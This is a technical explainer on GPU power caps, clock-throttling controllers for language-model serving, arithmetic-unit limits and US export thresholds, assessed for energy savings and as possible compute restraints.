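Training keeps the arithmetic units busy, so power caps usually slow it. Colangelo and colleagues at Emerald AI, a company that helps data centres adjust their power use to the electricity grid, measured the slowdown in 131 half-hour runs. They trained four open models on groups of 8, 16 or 32 H200s, with caps from 200 to 700 W. For each job they divided the fraction of power saved by the fraction of speed lost, and averaged this ratio over the caps. A ratio of 1 means power and speed fall by the same fraction.

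The ratio ranged from 1.10 to 2.67. It was lowest for *dense* models, which use all their weights for every token. *Mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token, lost less speed, especially in fine-tuning, where the researchers trained a small set of added weights on top of a finished model. The last column applies each median ratio to a 30% cut in power:

| Training job | Median ratio | Approximate loss of speed |
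|---|---|---|
| Dense models | 1.27 | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts, training from scratch | 1.43 | 21% |
| Mixture-of-experts, fine-tuning | 2.10 | 14% |

This is again because the caps lowered the SM clock but not the memory clock, so jobs that relied more on memory kept more of their speed. Only the difference between dense models and mixture-of-experts fine-tuning was statistically clear. Six of the jobs gave similar ratios on H100s.

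An operator saving electricity would cap the fine-tuning job, because it loses the least speed. An authority trying to slow the training of a large dense model would get a larger slowdown from the same cut in power, but the cap would still slow other work on similar chips. The difference between 24% and 14% is small compared with what a restraint would need to leave ordinary work nearly untouched.

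An average ratio above 1 can hide a sharp drop at the lowest cap. In the *AI Application Benchmarking* tests, an H200 training Llama 3 8B processed 34,107 tokens a second at 700 W, 22,286 at 400 W and 8,915 at 200 W. If the chip always drew its full cap, it used 13% less energy per token at 400 W than at 700 W, but 9% more at 200 W. The H100 lost only 18% of its speed at 400 W, compared with 35% for the H200, and at 200 W it still used less energy per token than at 700 W. At low caps, the H200's faster memory is a disadvantage because it leaves less power for the cores.

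Meta measured the parts of a training job separately on its GB200 chips, which can draw up to 1,200 W. Ardestani and colleagues found that memory bandwidth stayed the same down to 1,000 W and was 15% lower at 800 W. The power limit also had little effect on matrix multiplications with fewer than about 1,500 operations per byte, although the chip's arithmetic slows at lower limits. When Meta planned the data centre, it had only simulations of whole training jobs, which predicted a 5% loss of speed at 1,000 W and 12% at 900 W. Once the chips were running, Meta raised its limit from 960 to 1,020 W, which made the expected workloads 2 to 3% faster.

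The savings can look smaller when researchers measure a whole computer. In *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) connected a wattmeter to a server and trained an image classifier on GPUs from five NVIDIA generations. The best cap made two workstation cards, the RTX A6000 and the RTX 5000 Ada, only 4 to 5% more efficient, although some older cards gained more. They cite a gain of up to 45% on an H100 from a test that used a different measurement method. That gain may be larger because of the H100 itself, because the calculation left out most of the server's power, or both.

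### One slow chip in a synchronised group

In all these multi-chip training tests, every chip in the group had the same cap. If only one chip has a lower cap, the others have to wait for it. For example, if 1,000 chips each need eight seconds of arithmetic per step and one of them drops to half speed, the step takes 16 seconds and the other 999 chips wait for half of it. The job then runs at half speed, although the group has lost only 0.05% of its computing capacity.

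When Ardestani and colleagues lowered the power limit of one server in a training job, the whole job slowed down, and the other servers drew less power because they were waiting for it.

Small differences between chips can slow a whole group even when nobody sets a limit. In *Lit Silicon*, Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on eight of AMD's MI300X chips in one server. The chips had identical work, but hotter ones ran at lower clocks, with a gap of about 6% between the fastest and slowest of the four chips they compared. The faster chips finished their arithmetic early and waited for the slower ones. Lowering the caps of only the faster chips cut power use by 4% with almost no loss of throughput. Shifting some power to the slower chips, with the total unchanged, made training 3% faster. A power cut that has almost no effect on training speed when applied to a faster chip can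 therefore slow all eight when applied to a slower one.

In large clusters the losses are much bigger. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) estimates that slow workers affected 42.5% of the training jobs in one cluster and wasted 10.4% of its GPU hours. Every job that ran more than three times slower than it should have was large, and fewer than 3% of its workers caused the slowdown. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites another study of clusters with over 10,000 GPUs, where 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had faults that slowed a component without stopping it. On average, those jobs took about 35% longer to finish.

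Low clocks cause only some of these delays, since chips can also be left waiting when the work is divided unevenly. But *Guard* (2026), which describes a system for finding slow machines, confirms that a single GPU running below its normal clock can hold up the exchange of data for every chip in a job. It lists overheating, unstable power and ageing parts among the causes. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) found that the GPUs at the rear of H200 servers regularly ran hotter, lowered their clocks more often and delayed the others.

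If an authority limited only a few chips in a large training run, an operator with spare machines could replace the limited ones. Operators already look for slow machines, and in the 504-GPU training run that *From Detection to Recovery* describes, they repeatedly excluded servers whose speed had dropped. The authority would therefore have to limit more chips than the operator could replace. Limiting a few chips also wouldn't slow a service that runs many independent copies of a model, because the copies do not wait for each other.

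### Why a cap in watts does not cap computation

The same power can support very different amounts of work. Luo and colleagues' two Blackwell cards together drew about 840 W while generating 48 tokens per second for a single request. With 16 requests arriving each second, they drew 802 W and generated 1,494 tokens per second. A cap of about 400 W per card would allow both workloads, although the second generates 31 times as many tokens per second.

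Better software also gets more work out of each watt. López-Rauhut and colleagues quadrupled the number of images their RTX A6000 processed per joule by using lower-precision numbers, a faster attention method and compiled code. A company already using these improvements could not repeat that gain, but a power cap would give it a strong reason to look for other improvements.

Capping the power of each chip can increase the total computation in a data centre. Meta had a fixed supply of electricity, so lower power per GPU left room for more GPUs. Its simulations predicted that a site with 1,000 W GPUs would do 9% more work than one with fewer GPUs at 1,200 W. To limit total computation, a rule that capped the power of each chip would also have to limit the number of chips.

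Chips do not always stay within very low power caps. The H200 exceeded its 200 W cap by about 50 W when streaming data, and the MI300X did not reliably enforce caps below 400 W in the *AI Application Benchmarking* tests. Power use also varies between chips of the same model. Ujeniya and colleagues found one H200 whose memory consistently drew about 10% more power than the memory of the others, which leaves less power for its cores under the same cap.

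Even where a cap works as intended, its effect on speed depends on the job. The following results all come from H200s with caps of 280 or 300 W:

| Work | Cap | Loss of speed compared with 700 W |
|---|---|---|
| Decode for one user, models of about 4 billion parameters | 280 W | less than 3% |
| Decode with large batches and long answers | 280 W | up to 44% |
| Llama 3 8B on a fully loaded server | 300 W | 48% |
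| Training an image classifier (ViT-L/16) | 300 W | 52% |

On this chip, the cap slowed training and heavy use by about half but barely affected a single user. That might suit an authority that wanted to stop mass use of a model, but not one worried about a single copy that reasons at length. On the Blackwell cards, by contrast, a 300 W cap cut a single request to a third of its speed but slowed a busy server by only about a tenth. An authority would need to know the chip, the model and the number of requests to predict which work a cap will slow, and the number of requests can change from minute to minute.

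## Throttling by prediction

The lowest clock speed that still serves every user on time depends on how many requests arrive and how long the prompts and answers are. Operators define "on time" with a *service-level objective* (SLO), a promised limit on response time. A service might promise that 99% of answers will finish within 30 seconds. When few people are using the service, the GPU could run slowly and still keep this promise, so running at full speed wastes energy. Researchers have built controllers that detect when there is time to spare and lower the clock speed as far as the SLO allows.

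The load is hard to follow because it varies on every timescale. *DualScale* (Basit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divided seven days of language model requests on Microsoft's Azure cloud into windows of 0.1 to 10,000 seconds and calculated how much the request rate varied between windows of the same length. The variance was about 0.7 times the mean at the scale of hours and rose to 1.4 times for the shortest windows. A clock speed that is high enough for one second may therefore be too low for the next.

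### Why reacting is late

The simplest controller measures the load and then corrects the clock. *Power Sloshing in Compound Servers for Large-Scale AI Inference Workloads*, by Cho, Stojkovic and colleagues, describes one they built at Meta. Every 100 milliseconds it reads the GPU's utilisation, the share of time the GPU is busy. It lowers the clock by one step if utilisation is below a target range, and raises it straight to its maximum if utilisation is above the range.

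In an hour-long test on one of Meta's production models, under deliberately difficult load, a cautious target cut average power by 11% and raised the share of time intervals that missed the latency target from 4% to 5%. A more aggressive target cut power by 24%, but 14% of intervals missed the latency target. Most of the misses came when load rose suddenly, because requests are already queuing behind a slow GPU by the time utilisation passes the threshold.

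Language models make this harder because one answer can take many seconds. A controller that reacts only after an answer misses its deadline is too late to fix the problem. Measuring the current speed gives an earlier warning, but that speed can change before the answer is finished, as the KV cache grows and other requests join and leave the batch. On A100s running Llama 2 13B, KV cache growth slowed generation by up to 18%, and changes in the batch slowed it by up to 45%.

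Those measurements come from *throttLL’eM* (Kakolyris, Masouros and colleagues, 2024), which describes a controller that forecasts such changes. With a good estimate of each answer's length, the controller can calculate when each request will leave the batch, how large the KV cache will be at each step, and whether the remaining tokens will arrive before the deadline.

### How throttLL'eM chooses a clock

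The system must meet two SLOs. Tokens must arrive no more than 200 milliseconds apart on average, which is about as fast as people read. Each answer has a deadline of 23 to 44 seconds, depending on the model and the number of GPUs. Kakolyris and colleagues set this deadline by running the service at full clock speed and maximum load and measuring the time within which 99% of requests finished.

When a request arrives, the controller first needs an estimate of the answer's length. Other researchers have trained small language models to estimate this from the prompt, with errors of up to about 30%. The controller records the estimate in a table, along with the prompt's length and the step at which the request would start. Each decode step adds one token to every request in the batch, so a request should finish after as many steps as its answer has tokens. The controller can then predict the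 batch size at each future step by counting the requests that should still be unfinished.

The KV cache follows from the same table. The serving software stores the cache in blocks that each hold a fixed number of tokens, so each request will need

blocks = (prompt tokens + answer tokens so far) ÷ tokens per block, rounded up.

Adding up the blocks of all unfinished requests gives the size of the cache at each step.

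A learned model then predicts the number of decode steps per second from the number of GPUs, the batch size, the number of cache blocks and the clock. This predictor is a set of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. To train it, the researchers ran the language model at many batch sizes and randomly chosen clocks, which took up to a day for Llama 3 70B.

Before accepting a new request, the controller checks whether it would fit at full clock speed. The cache must fit in memory, the average gap between tokens must stay within 200 milliseconds, and every request in the batch must still meet its deadline. If the new request fails a check, it normally waits in a queue. If it passes, the controller searches for the lowest clock speed that still passes the speed and deadline checks. It repeatedly halves the range of possible clock speeds, so it tests only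 a few.

As an invented example, suppose a request needs 400 more tokens within 20 seconds. The GPU must therefore run at least 20 steps a second. The learned model makes these predictions:

| Clock | Predicted steps per second | Time for 400 tokens | Meets the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 840 MHz | 18 | 22.2 s | no |
| 1,050 MHz | 22 | 18.2 s | yes |
| 1,410 MHz | 26 | 15.4 s | yes |

The controller picks 1,050 MHz. In practice the predicted speed changes from step to step as the cache grows and other requests finish, so the controller adds up the predicted durations of all the steps.

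When the answer lengths were known, the forecasts were accurate, with an average error of 0.19% for batch size and 2.26% for the KV cache. The speed model was off by 2.8 to 5.8% on average, depending on the language model and the number of GPUs. Together, these errors shifted the predicted timing by about 0.43 milliseconds per step, while a step took 15 to 30 milliseconds. Over 400 steps, that adds up to less than 0.2 seconds.

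Kakolyris and colleagues measured the savings by replaying an hour of Azure requests on A100s. throttLL'eM used 24.7% less energy on average than NVIDIA's Triton inference server, which ran the GPUs at their default 1,410 MHz. In a further test with Llama 2 13B, throttLL'eM could also change how many GPUs it used as load rose and fell (*autoscaling*). It used 43.8% less energy than Triton running on four GPUs. Autoscaling alone saved 20.8%, and lowering the clock alone saved 30.6%.

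Some of the saving comes from larger batches. At a lower clock, each request stays on the GPU longer, so more requests overlap and share each read of the weights. Compared with autoscaling alone, throttLL'eM used 24.5% larger batches and 24.3% fewer steps.

The researchers compared throttLL'eM with a second controller, which they modelled on ReTail, an earlier system for general online services. The second controller also predicted response times, but it used the current batch and cache sizes instead of future ones, and it had a simpler speed model. throttLL'eM used 11.9% less energy. Both differences contributed, so forecasting the batch and cache sizes accounts for only part of the saving.

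### What later systems changed

throttLL'eM mostly leaves prefill alone. On its hardware, prefill took about 175 milliseconds and a clock change about 200, so prefill would usually be over before a new clock took effect. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *GreenLLM*, instead run prefill and decode on separate GPUs and control each with a different method.

For prefill, GreenLLM uses prediction. It estimates how long the waiting prompts would take at full clock, from a curve fitted to earlier measurements, and assumes that halving the clock doubles this time. It then calculates

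energy = power at that clock × busy time + idle power × time left before the deadline

and picks the clock that uses the least energy and still finishes on time. For decode, it mainly reacts. It looks up a suitable range of clocks for the current number of tokens per second, then corrects the clock every 20 milliseconds in steps of 15 MHz, depending on how far apart the tokens are arriving.

Basit and colleagues explain why the two phases suit different methods. A prompt usually passes through prefill in a single step, so prefill load comes in short bursts. A request stays in decode for hundreds or thousands of steps, so decode load changes more smoothly and a controller has time to correct itself. Their system looks several batches ahead for prefill and uses a simpler rule for decode.

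GreenLLM saved 29 to 34% of GPU energy on Azure requests, compared with NVIDIA's default clock control. On requests to Alibaba's chat service, the saving fell from 27.5% at one request a second to 6.8% at ten, because a busy GPU has little spare time. NVIDIA's default is also easy to improve on at low load because it keeps the clock high. When Liu and colleagues varied the decode load in a regular wave, the default kept the clock between about 1.1 and 1.4 GHz throughout, while GreenLLM lowered it to about 450 MHz as the load fell.

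*BEAM* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, May 2026) jointly chooses the clock speed and the batching. Suppose two requests arrive a moment apart. If the GPU waits and processes them together, it reads the weights once instead of twice, but the first request is delayed. A higher clock speed can make up for the delay. A controller that sets the clock speed without changing the batching could miss this combination, even if the combination uses less energy overall.

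BEAM adjusts the clock, the number of prompt tokens the GPU processes at once, and the number of groups requests are split into as they pass through a chain of GPUs. For each combination it considers, it simulates the coming schedule using about 30 minutes of earlier measurements. Its predictions were off by about 26% for the time to the first token and 15% for the time between tokens, but Lee and colleagues report that it still met its SLOs. On eight A100s running Llama 3 70B, BEAM used up to 51% less GPU energy than vLLM, a widely used serving program that does not make these adjustments.

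AdaptShift, which Cui and colleagues released in November 2026, makes two changes to the basic method. First, it picks the clock speed that uses the least energy among those that meet the deadline, which is not always the slowest one. On an H20 running a 14-billion-parameter model, the most efficient clock speed rose from 690 MHz at three requests a second to about 1,140 MHz at eight.

Second, it accounts for the delay before a new clock takes effect. It always raises the clock immediately to protect the deadline. Before lowering it, AdaptShift calculates the longest delay at which the change would still be worthwhile:

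break-even delay = expected number of steps × energy saved per step ÷ reduction in power.

It lowers the clock only if at least 75% of the changes measured on that type of GPU took effect within this time.

On the H20, for example, lowering the clock from 1,590 to 1,140 MHz saved 1.11 joules per decode step and reduced power by about 133 W. If the lower clock would suit only one step, the break-even delay is about 8 milliseconds. Fewer than 60% of clock changes were that fast, so AdaptShift would leave the clock alone. If the lower clock would suit five steps, the break-even delay is about 42 milliseconds. More than 75% of changes met that limit, so AdaptShift would lower the clock.

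When Cui and colleagues removed this check, energy use fell by about another 4%, but the share of requests that missed the limit on time per token rose from 1.75% to 29.05%. Counting the delay therefore mainly helps keep the service on time.

Across six set-ups and two records of real requests, AdaptShift saved 20.0 to 40.2% of GPU energy compared with NVIDIA's default. It saved 1.11 to 2.40 times as much energy as a single fixed clock, chosen for each type of GPU after preliminary tests. At the low end of that range, the fixed clock achieved about 90% of AdaptShift's saving without any forecasting.

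The headline savings of these systems do not show which one is best, because the researchers used different baselines, hardware and deadlines:

| System | Compared with | GPUs | Limit on time between tokens | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| throttLL'eM, clock only | Triton | A100 | 200 ms | 24.7% on average |
| throttLL'eM with autoscaling | Triton on four GPUs | A100 | 200 ms | 43.8% |
| GreenLLM | NVIDIA's default clock control | A100 | 100 ms | up to 34% |
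| BEAM | vLLM | A100 | 200 ms | up to 51% |
| AdaptShift | NVIDIA's default clock control | A40, H20, GB200 | 50 ms | 20.0 to 40.2% |

A looser limit or a lighter load gives a GPU more time to run slowly. Cui and colleagues ran throttLL'eM and GreenLLM on their own hardware, where AdaptShift produced up to 1.41 times as many tokens per joule. Using the same hardware makes the comparison fairer, but it still relies on their own adaptation of at least one rival system.

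### Prediction inside the chip

All of these controllers run as software on the server and adjust the clock no more than once every few milliseconds. The work on the chip changes much faster, as the millisecond power peaks on AMD's MI300X showed. *Predict; Do not React for Enabling Efficient Fine Grain DVFS in GPUs* (Bharadwaj, Das and colleagues, 2022) proposes a predictor for steps of one microsecond. It would suit chips whose on-die voltage regulators can change voltage and frequency within nanoseconds. The software-controlled clock changes that Cui and colleagues timed took about 10,000 times as long as one of these steps.

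At this timescale, a GPU's behaviour looks chaotic, and one microsecond is a poor guide to the next. The predictor therefore uses the *program counter* of each small group of threads, which holds the position of the group's next instruction. GPU programs repeat the same loops many times, so what happened the last time a group reached an instruction is a good predictor of what will happen this time. If the group is about to wait for memory, for example, lowering the clock would barely slow the program.

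Across a wide range of GPU programs, this method improved prediction accuracy by 32% on average. With steps of 50 microseconds, it also did 19% better than the best earlier method on a measure that combines energy use with the square of the running time. These results are for GPU programs in general, not for language model services with deadlines.

### Moving power between chips and servers

When a cluster is short of power, the operator has to decide which machines to slow. *PowerGrad* (Nam, Pothukuchi and colleagues) estimates how much each workload would gain from an extra watt and moves power to where it helps most. Suppose ten more watts would make one server 3% faster, while ten fewer would make another 1% slower. Moving ten watts from the second to the first would increase their combined output if both normally do the same amount of work.

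PowerGrad makes this estimate from counters on the processor, which record how many instructions it completes and how long it waits for memory. Power readings are not enough, because in the researchers' tests a CPU running Llama 3.1 8B drew more than 60 W even while it was waiting for memory and would have gained little from more power. PowerGrad predicts how a change in power would affect the current work, rather than forecasting future load. It makes a small change and measures again, every 100 milliseconds within a server and every few seconds across the cluster.

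On average, the estimates accounted for only about half of the variation in measured performance. PowerGrad keeps correcting itself, so it mainly needs to get the direction right. On 16 servers with two older Intel CPUs each, it shortened average response times by 22.9% compared with the best rival method that also needed no information from the software. On newer CPUs with built-in AI units, the improvement was 9.0%.

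Nam and colleagues could test PowerGrad only on CPUs, because it needs counter readings while a program is running, and NVIDIA's profiling tool provides them only after each GPU program has finished.

Meta's controller moves power between CPUs and GPUs, but only within one server and without this kind of prediction. Servers normally give each component a fixed power limit, such as 1,000 W for each GPU and 300 W for the CPU. Cho and colleagues found that in more than 60% of Meta's AI inference servers, some GPUs left 20 to 40% of their allotted power unused. When the server is short of power, their controller sets the GPU's clock speed, estimates the power the GPU will draw at that speed, and gives the CPU the rest.

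With a tight limit on the whole server, this produced up to 1.83 times as much work per watt as fixed limits for each component. If an authority capped a server's total power but let its operator divide it freely, the operator could therefore recover much of the lost speed by moving power to the component that needs it most.

### Where prediction fails

If an answer is shorter than predicted, the GPU has run faster than necessary and wasted some energy, while a longer answer may miss its deadline. Suppose the answer in the earlier example, predicted to be 400 tokens and due in 20 seconds, runs to 500 tokens. At 1,050 MHz, the first 400 take 18.2 seconds, which leaves 1.8 seconds for the other 100. The GPU would need to run 55 steps a second, but its maximum is 26. If it had run at 1,410 MHz from the start, it would have finished in 19.2 seconds.

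throttLL'eM guards against this by adding a margin to every predicted length, in proportion to the predictor's usual error. If an answer exceeds even the extended length, the controller assumes that it will run to the maximum the model allows. The margin costs energy. In the example, adding 25% would lead the controller to pick 1,410 MHz, which meets the deadline but saves nothing. In the tests with a fixed number of GPUs, throttLL'eM produced 36.3% more tokens per joule than Triton with perfect length predictions and 30.0% more with errors of up to about 30%.

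Kakolyris and colleagues simulated these errors by adding random noise to the true answer lengths. A real predictor could do worse if it repeatedly underestimated the answer lengths for a certain kind of request. The answers in their Azure record were also only 10 to 700 tokens long, while reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens. If the error stayed at 30%, a 32,000-token answer could exceed its predicted length by 9,600 tokens, more than ten times the longest answer in that record.

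Sudden load causes a different kind of failure. throttLL'eM's projection assumes that no new requests will arrive, and the controller recalculates when one does. This works while the GPUs have capacity to spare. Once they reach their limit, a higher clock cannot help and the service needs more GPUs. A new instance takes over 20 seconds to start, and throttLL'eM missed some deadlines during these delays. AdaptShift also missed more of its limits under heavy load. When Cui and colleagues replayed the Azure requests at 1.5 times their original rate, 5.3% of requests exceeded the limit on time per token, compared with at most 1.75% at the slower rates they tested.

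The largest failure came when Cui and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model, on four GB200s, using a version of throttLL'eM adapted to their own serving software. With throttLL'eM, 95.2% of requests missed the limit on time per token, compared with 2.57% with AdaptShift. Each GPU held different *experts*, the parts of the model that handle only some of the tokens. The busiest GPU typically had 1.2 times the average load and sometimes nearly 1.8 times, and the others had to wait for it. throttLL'eM's speed model has no input for this imbalance, so throttLL'eM overestimated the GPUs' speed and set their clocks too low.

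Mixture-of-experts models do not always cause this failure. Kakolyris and colleagues ran throttLL'eM with another such model, Mixtral 8x7B, on eight A10G GPUs. The system met its deadline and reduced average power by 35.9%. They split the model's matrices across all eight GPUs instead of giving each GPU different experts, which probably kept the load even. How the operator splits a model across GPUs can therefore matter as much to the forecast as the model itself.

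A smaller change can also make predictions inaccurate. When Cui and colleagues trained a speed predictor on a 32-billion-parameter model and used it for a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, its average error for decode was 18%. AdaptShift's own predictor had an error of 3%. It predicts the time for each basic operation, such as a matrix multiplication of a given size, and adds up the times for the model being run. It still needs new measurements for each type of GPU.

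### Forecasting load and forecasting misuse

throttLL'eM and AdaptShift deal only with energy and response times, but their speed models could also help with restraint. An authority could replace the deadline with a speed limit, and the controller would then choose the highest clock that keeps the predicted speed below it. With the invented numbers above, a limit of 20 steps a second would give 840 MHz. This would address a weakness of fixed limits, whose effect depends on the chip, the model and the load, because the controller would adjust the clock as these changed.

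The range of available clocks limits how far throttling could slow a model. On the A100s in Kakolyris and colleagues' tests, the time between tokens only about doubled between a small batch at a high clock and a large batch at a low clock, even though the clock ranged from 1,410 down to 210 MHz. An authority that wanted to slow decode tenfold could use the speed model to find out that no available clock would do it. A lower clock would also slow every other request in the same batch.

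The existing controllers are also designed to disrupt the service as little as possible. They slow individual answers within the time allowed, while larger batches let the service handle the same number of requests. When they can't predict that a lower clock will be fast enough, they speed up. AdaptShift sets the highest clock if a workload is larger than any it has measurements for, and throttLL'eM does the same if a request is already bound to miss its deadline. This is sensible for a service with customers, but a restraint that did the same would fail to slow the workloads it predicts least well. A restraint would have to slow down when its predictions are uncertain, even though this would sometimes slow harmless work.

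They also depend on an honest operator. The serving software supplies the prompt lengths, batch sizes and deadlines, and AdaptShift runs as a module inside that software. An operator who wanted more speed could set tighter deadlines, report longer answers or switch the module off. Even a user without access to the server might be able to keep the clock high by sending a stream of pointless requests, because AdaptShift allows less time for each step when requests are waiting. With the settings in Cui and colleagues' tests, five waiting requests halve the time allowed. A predictor in the chip's circuits, like the one Bharadwaj and colleagues propose, would be harder to deceive in this way, but it forecasts how a program will use the hardware, not what the program is for.

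Forecasting load is therefore a different task from detecting forbidden workloads. The Azure record that Kakolyris and colleagues used contained the lengths of prompts and answers but, for privacy reasons, none of the text. They filled the requests with artificial text of the same lengths, and throttLL'eM could still set the GPU's clock speed because it doesn't use the meaning of a request. It would set the same speed for a recipe request as for a request for help with a cyberattack if the two had the same lengths and deadlines and arrived under the same load.

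## Limits on tensor cores and other arithmetic units

A lower clock slows every SM, whatever it is computing. A limit on specific arithmetic units can be narrower, because each SM has separate circuits for different number formats. Scientific simulations often use 64-bit numbers, and computer graphics mostly uses 32-bit ones. AI models use 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and the tensor cores do most of that arithmetic. If an authority slowed only the tensor cores, games and simulations might run almost as fast as before.

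### Four ways to restrict arithmetic

The least selective way to limit arithmetic is to disable whole SMs, which cuts every kind of arithmetic in the same proportion. Manufacturers do this permanently at the factory, as NVIDIA does with the H100. A less drastic option is NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which lets an administrator divide one chip into several smaller ones, each with its own SMs and share of memory, and so confine a program to part of the chip. Ma and Forzani describe this feature as coarse and static because it cannot change how the chip is divided while a program is running.

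A second way is to make each SM start fewer instructions per clock cycle. NVIDIA's standard tools have no setting for this. Ma and Forzani considered this approach for their throttle but rejected it because designers would have to rework the logic that fetches, schedules and issues instructions.

The third way is to slow one number format, as NVIDIA does on its consumer cards. Each SM of the RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, has 128 units for 32-bit arithmetic and only two for 64-bit, so 64-bit work runs at a sixty-fourth of the speed. This limit is in the silicon, so software cannot lift it. The card's tensor cores reach 142 trillion operations a second when they multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the running total in 16 bits, but only 71 trillion when they keep it in 32 bits. Training usually needs the 32-bit total because rounding errors build up over long sums. The RTX A6000, a professional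 card with the same die design, runs at about 155 trillion either way. The circuits can therefore do the work at full speed, and NVIDIA must impose the limit when it configures the gaming card, in fuses or in firmware.

A chip can lack hardware support for a numerical precision. For example, the A100's tensor cores have no 8-bit floating-point mode because NVIDIA introduced that mode later, with Hopper. Blocking a supported precision at runtime would require a check inside each streaming multiprocessor (SM) to reject instructions that use it, which is still only a proposal.

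### What a mining card kept

In 2021 NVIDIA launched CMP, a line of cards for mining cryptocurrency. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) presented the line as a way to keep gaming cards for gamers. Most miners wanted cards for Ethereum. At that time, computers on the Ethereum network competed to guess a number that passed a mathematical test, and each guess required 64 reads from scattered places in a table of about 4 GB. Memory speed therefore limited mining speed, and NVIDIA could cut most of the cards' arithmetic capacity without making them worse for miners.

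The fastest of these cards, the CMP 170HX, uses the A100's die design with 70 SMs instead of 108. Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, measured what was left:

| Kind of work | Speed the hardware should reach | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 12.6 trillion operations a second | 0.39 trillion |
| 64-bit floating point | 6.3 trillion | about 0.19 trillion |
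| 16-bit floating point, without tensor cores | 50.5 trillion | close to full speed in two test programs, 6.3 trillion in two others |
| 32-bit integers | not stated | no significant limit |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,493 GB a second | full speed |

Software changes restored 32-bit arithmetic to about 6.2 trillion operations a second, half of what the hardware should reach, but Xing knew of no way to restore 64-bit arithmetic. Limits on different number formats can therefore differ in how easily software gets around them.

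Xing also ran a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and compared its speed with an estimate for an unrestricted card, scaled from results on an A100. Prefill reached 14 to 45% of the estimate even with the changed software, probably because the tensor cores were unusable. Decode reached 39 to 78%. Memory normally limits decode speed, but at 0.39 trillion operations a second, the card can do only about a quarter of an operation for each byte its memory delivers, and decode needs about one. Cutting a format's arithmetic speed to 1/32 therefore slows even decode, provided that the software relies on that format.

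The card also weakens Ma and Forzani's case against slowing particular instructions, because NVIDIA evidently had some way to do this on a standard die in 2021 without designing a new core. The limit's location is not public, but Xing suspects that it may be in the firmware of the GPU's system processor. The card shipped with it in place, and nobody has shown that the limit could be switched on and off at runtime.

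### Total processing performance

US export rules measure a chip's arithmetic with a single number, *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers.

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The rate is the chip's theoretical peak, excluding the extra speed that some chips gain from matrices with a regular pattern of zeros. If a chip handles several formats, the highest result counts.

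The H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, which matches the figure in Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The chip is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, but the numbers are half as long, so the TPP is the same. A manufacturer therefore cannot lower a chip's TPP by advertising a different precision.

NVIDIA has designed several chips to stay under these limits. The first rule, in 2022, restricted only chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links, so NVIDIA made the A800, which kept the A100's arithmetic speed but had slower links. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, closed this loophole by replacing the test with two simpler paragraphs based on TPP and *performance density* (BIS, 2023). Performance density is TPP divided by the die area in square millimetres.

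The RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,285. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes an exemption for consumer chips that ends at a TPP of 4,800. NVIDIA therefore made the RTX 4090 D for China with 114 working SMs instead of 128, which lowers the TPP to about 4,707 at the same clock. Tensor cores on gaming cards run at half rate when they keep 32-bit totals, but this doesn't lower the TPP because the rule counts the faster rate.

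For Chinese data centres NVIDIA made the H20, with the same Hopper design as the H200. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under a threshold of 2,400. NVIDIA disabled many of its SMs and slowed the tensor cores in the rest. The last two rows apply the roofline model to Llama 2 13B with a prompt of 8,192 tokens:

| | H200 | H20 | H20 as a share of H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations on tensor cores (trillion a second) | 989 | 148 | 15% |
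| 32-bit operations on ordinary units (trillion a second) | 67 | 44 | 66% |
| Memory bandwidth (TB a second) | 4.8 | 4.0 | 83% |
| Time to read the prompt | 0.2 s | 1.4 s | |
| Time per token of the answer | 6.8 ms | 8.2 ms | |

The H20 is nearly seven times slower than the H200 at reading a prompt, and similarly slower at training, but it writes an answer for one user almost as fast. A rule based only on arithmetic performance had barely limited decode, the stage that writes the answer, just as reasoning models were making decode more important. Xing notes that the US government restricted the H20 as well in April 2025. NVIDIA told investors that the new requirement covered chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or link bandwidth, neither of which TPP measures.

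### The thresholds in late 2026

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a limit on memory bandwidth. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export chips such as the H200 to China case by case, where it previously presumed that it would refuse. In November it extended its controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Together with the chip list from 2023, the main thresholds are:

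| What the rule covers | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre chips, upper tier | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more | licence needed |
| Data centre chips, lower tier | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to 5.92 | licence, or in some cases notice to BIS |
| Exports to China and Macau | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second | case-by-case review under conditions |
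| Data centres serving companies from embargoed countries | more than 12,000,000 TPP in total | licence needed |

AMD's MI325X is only slightly below the January limits. Introl puts its total processing performance (TPP) at 20,800 and its memory bandwidth at 6,000 GB a second. The data centre threshold corresponds to about 758 H200s, and it can apply across several sites if their operator links them to work as one.

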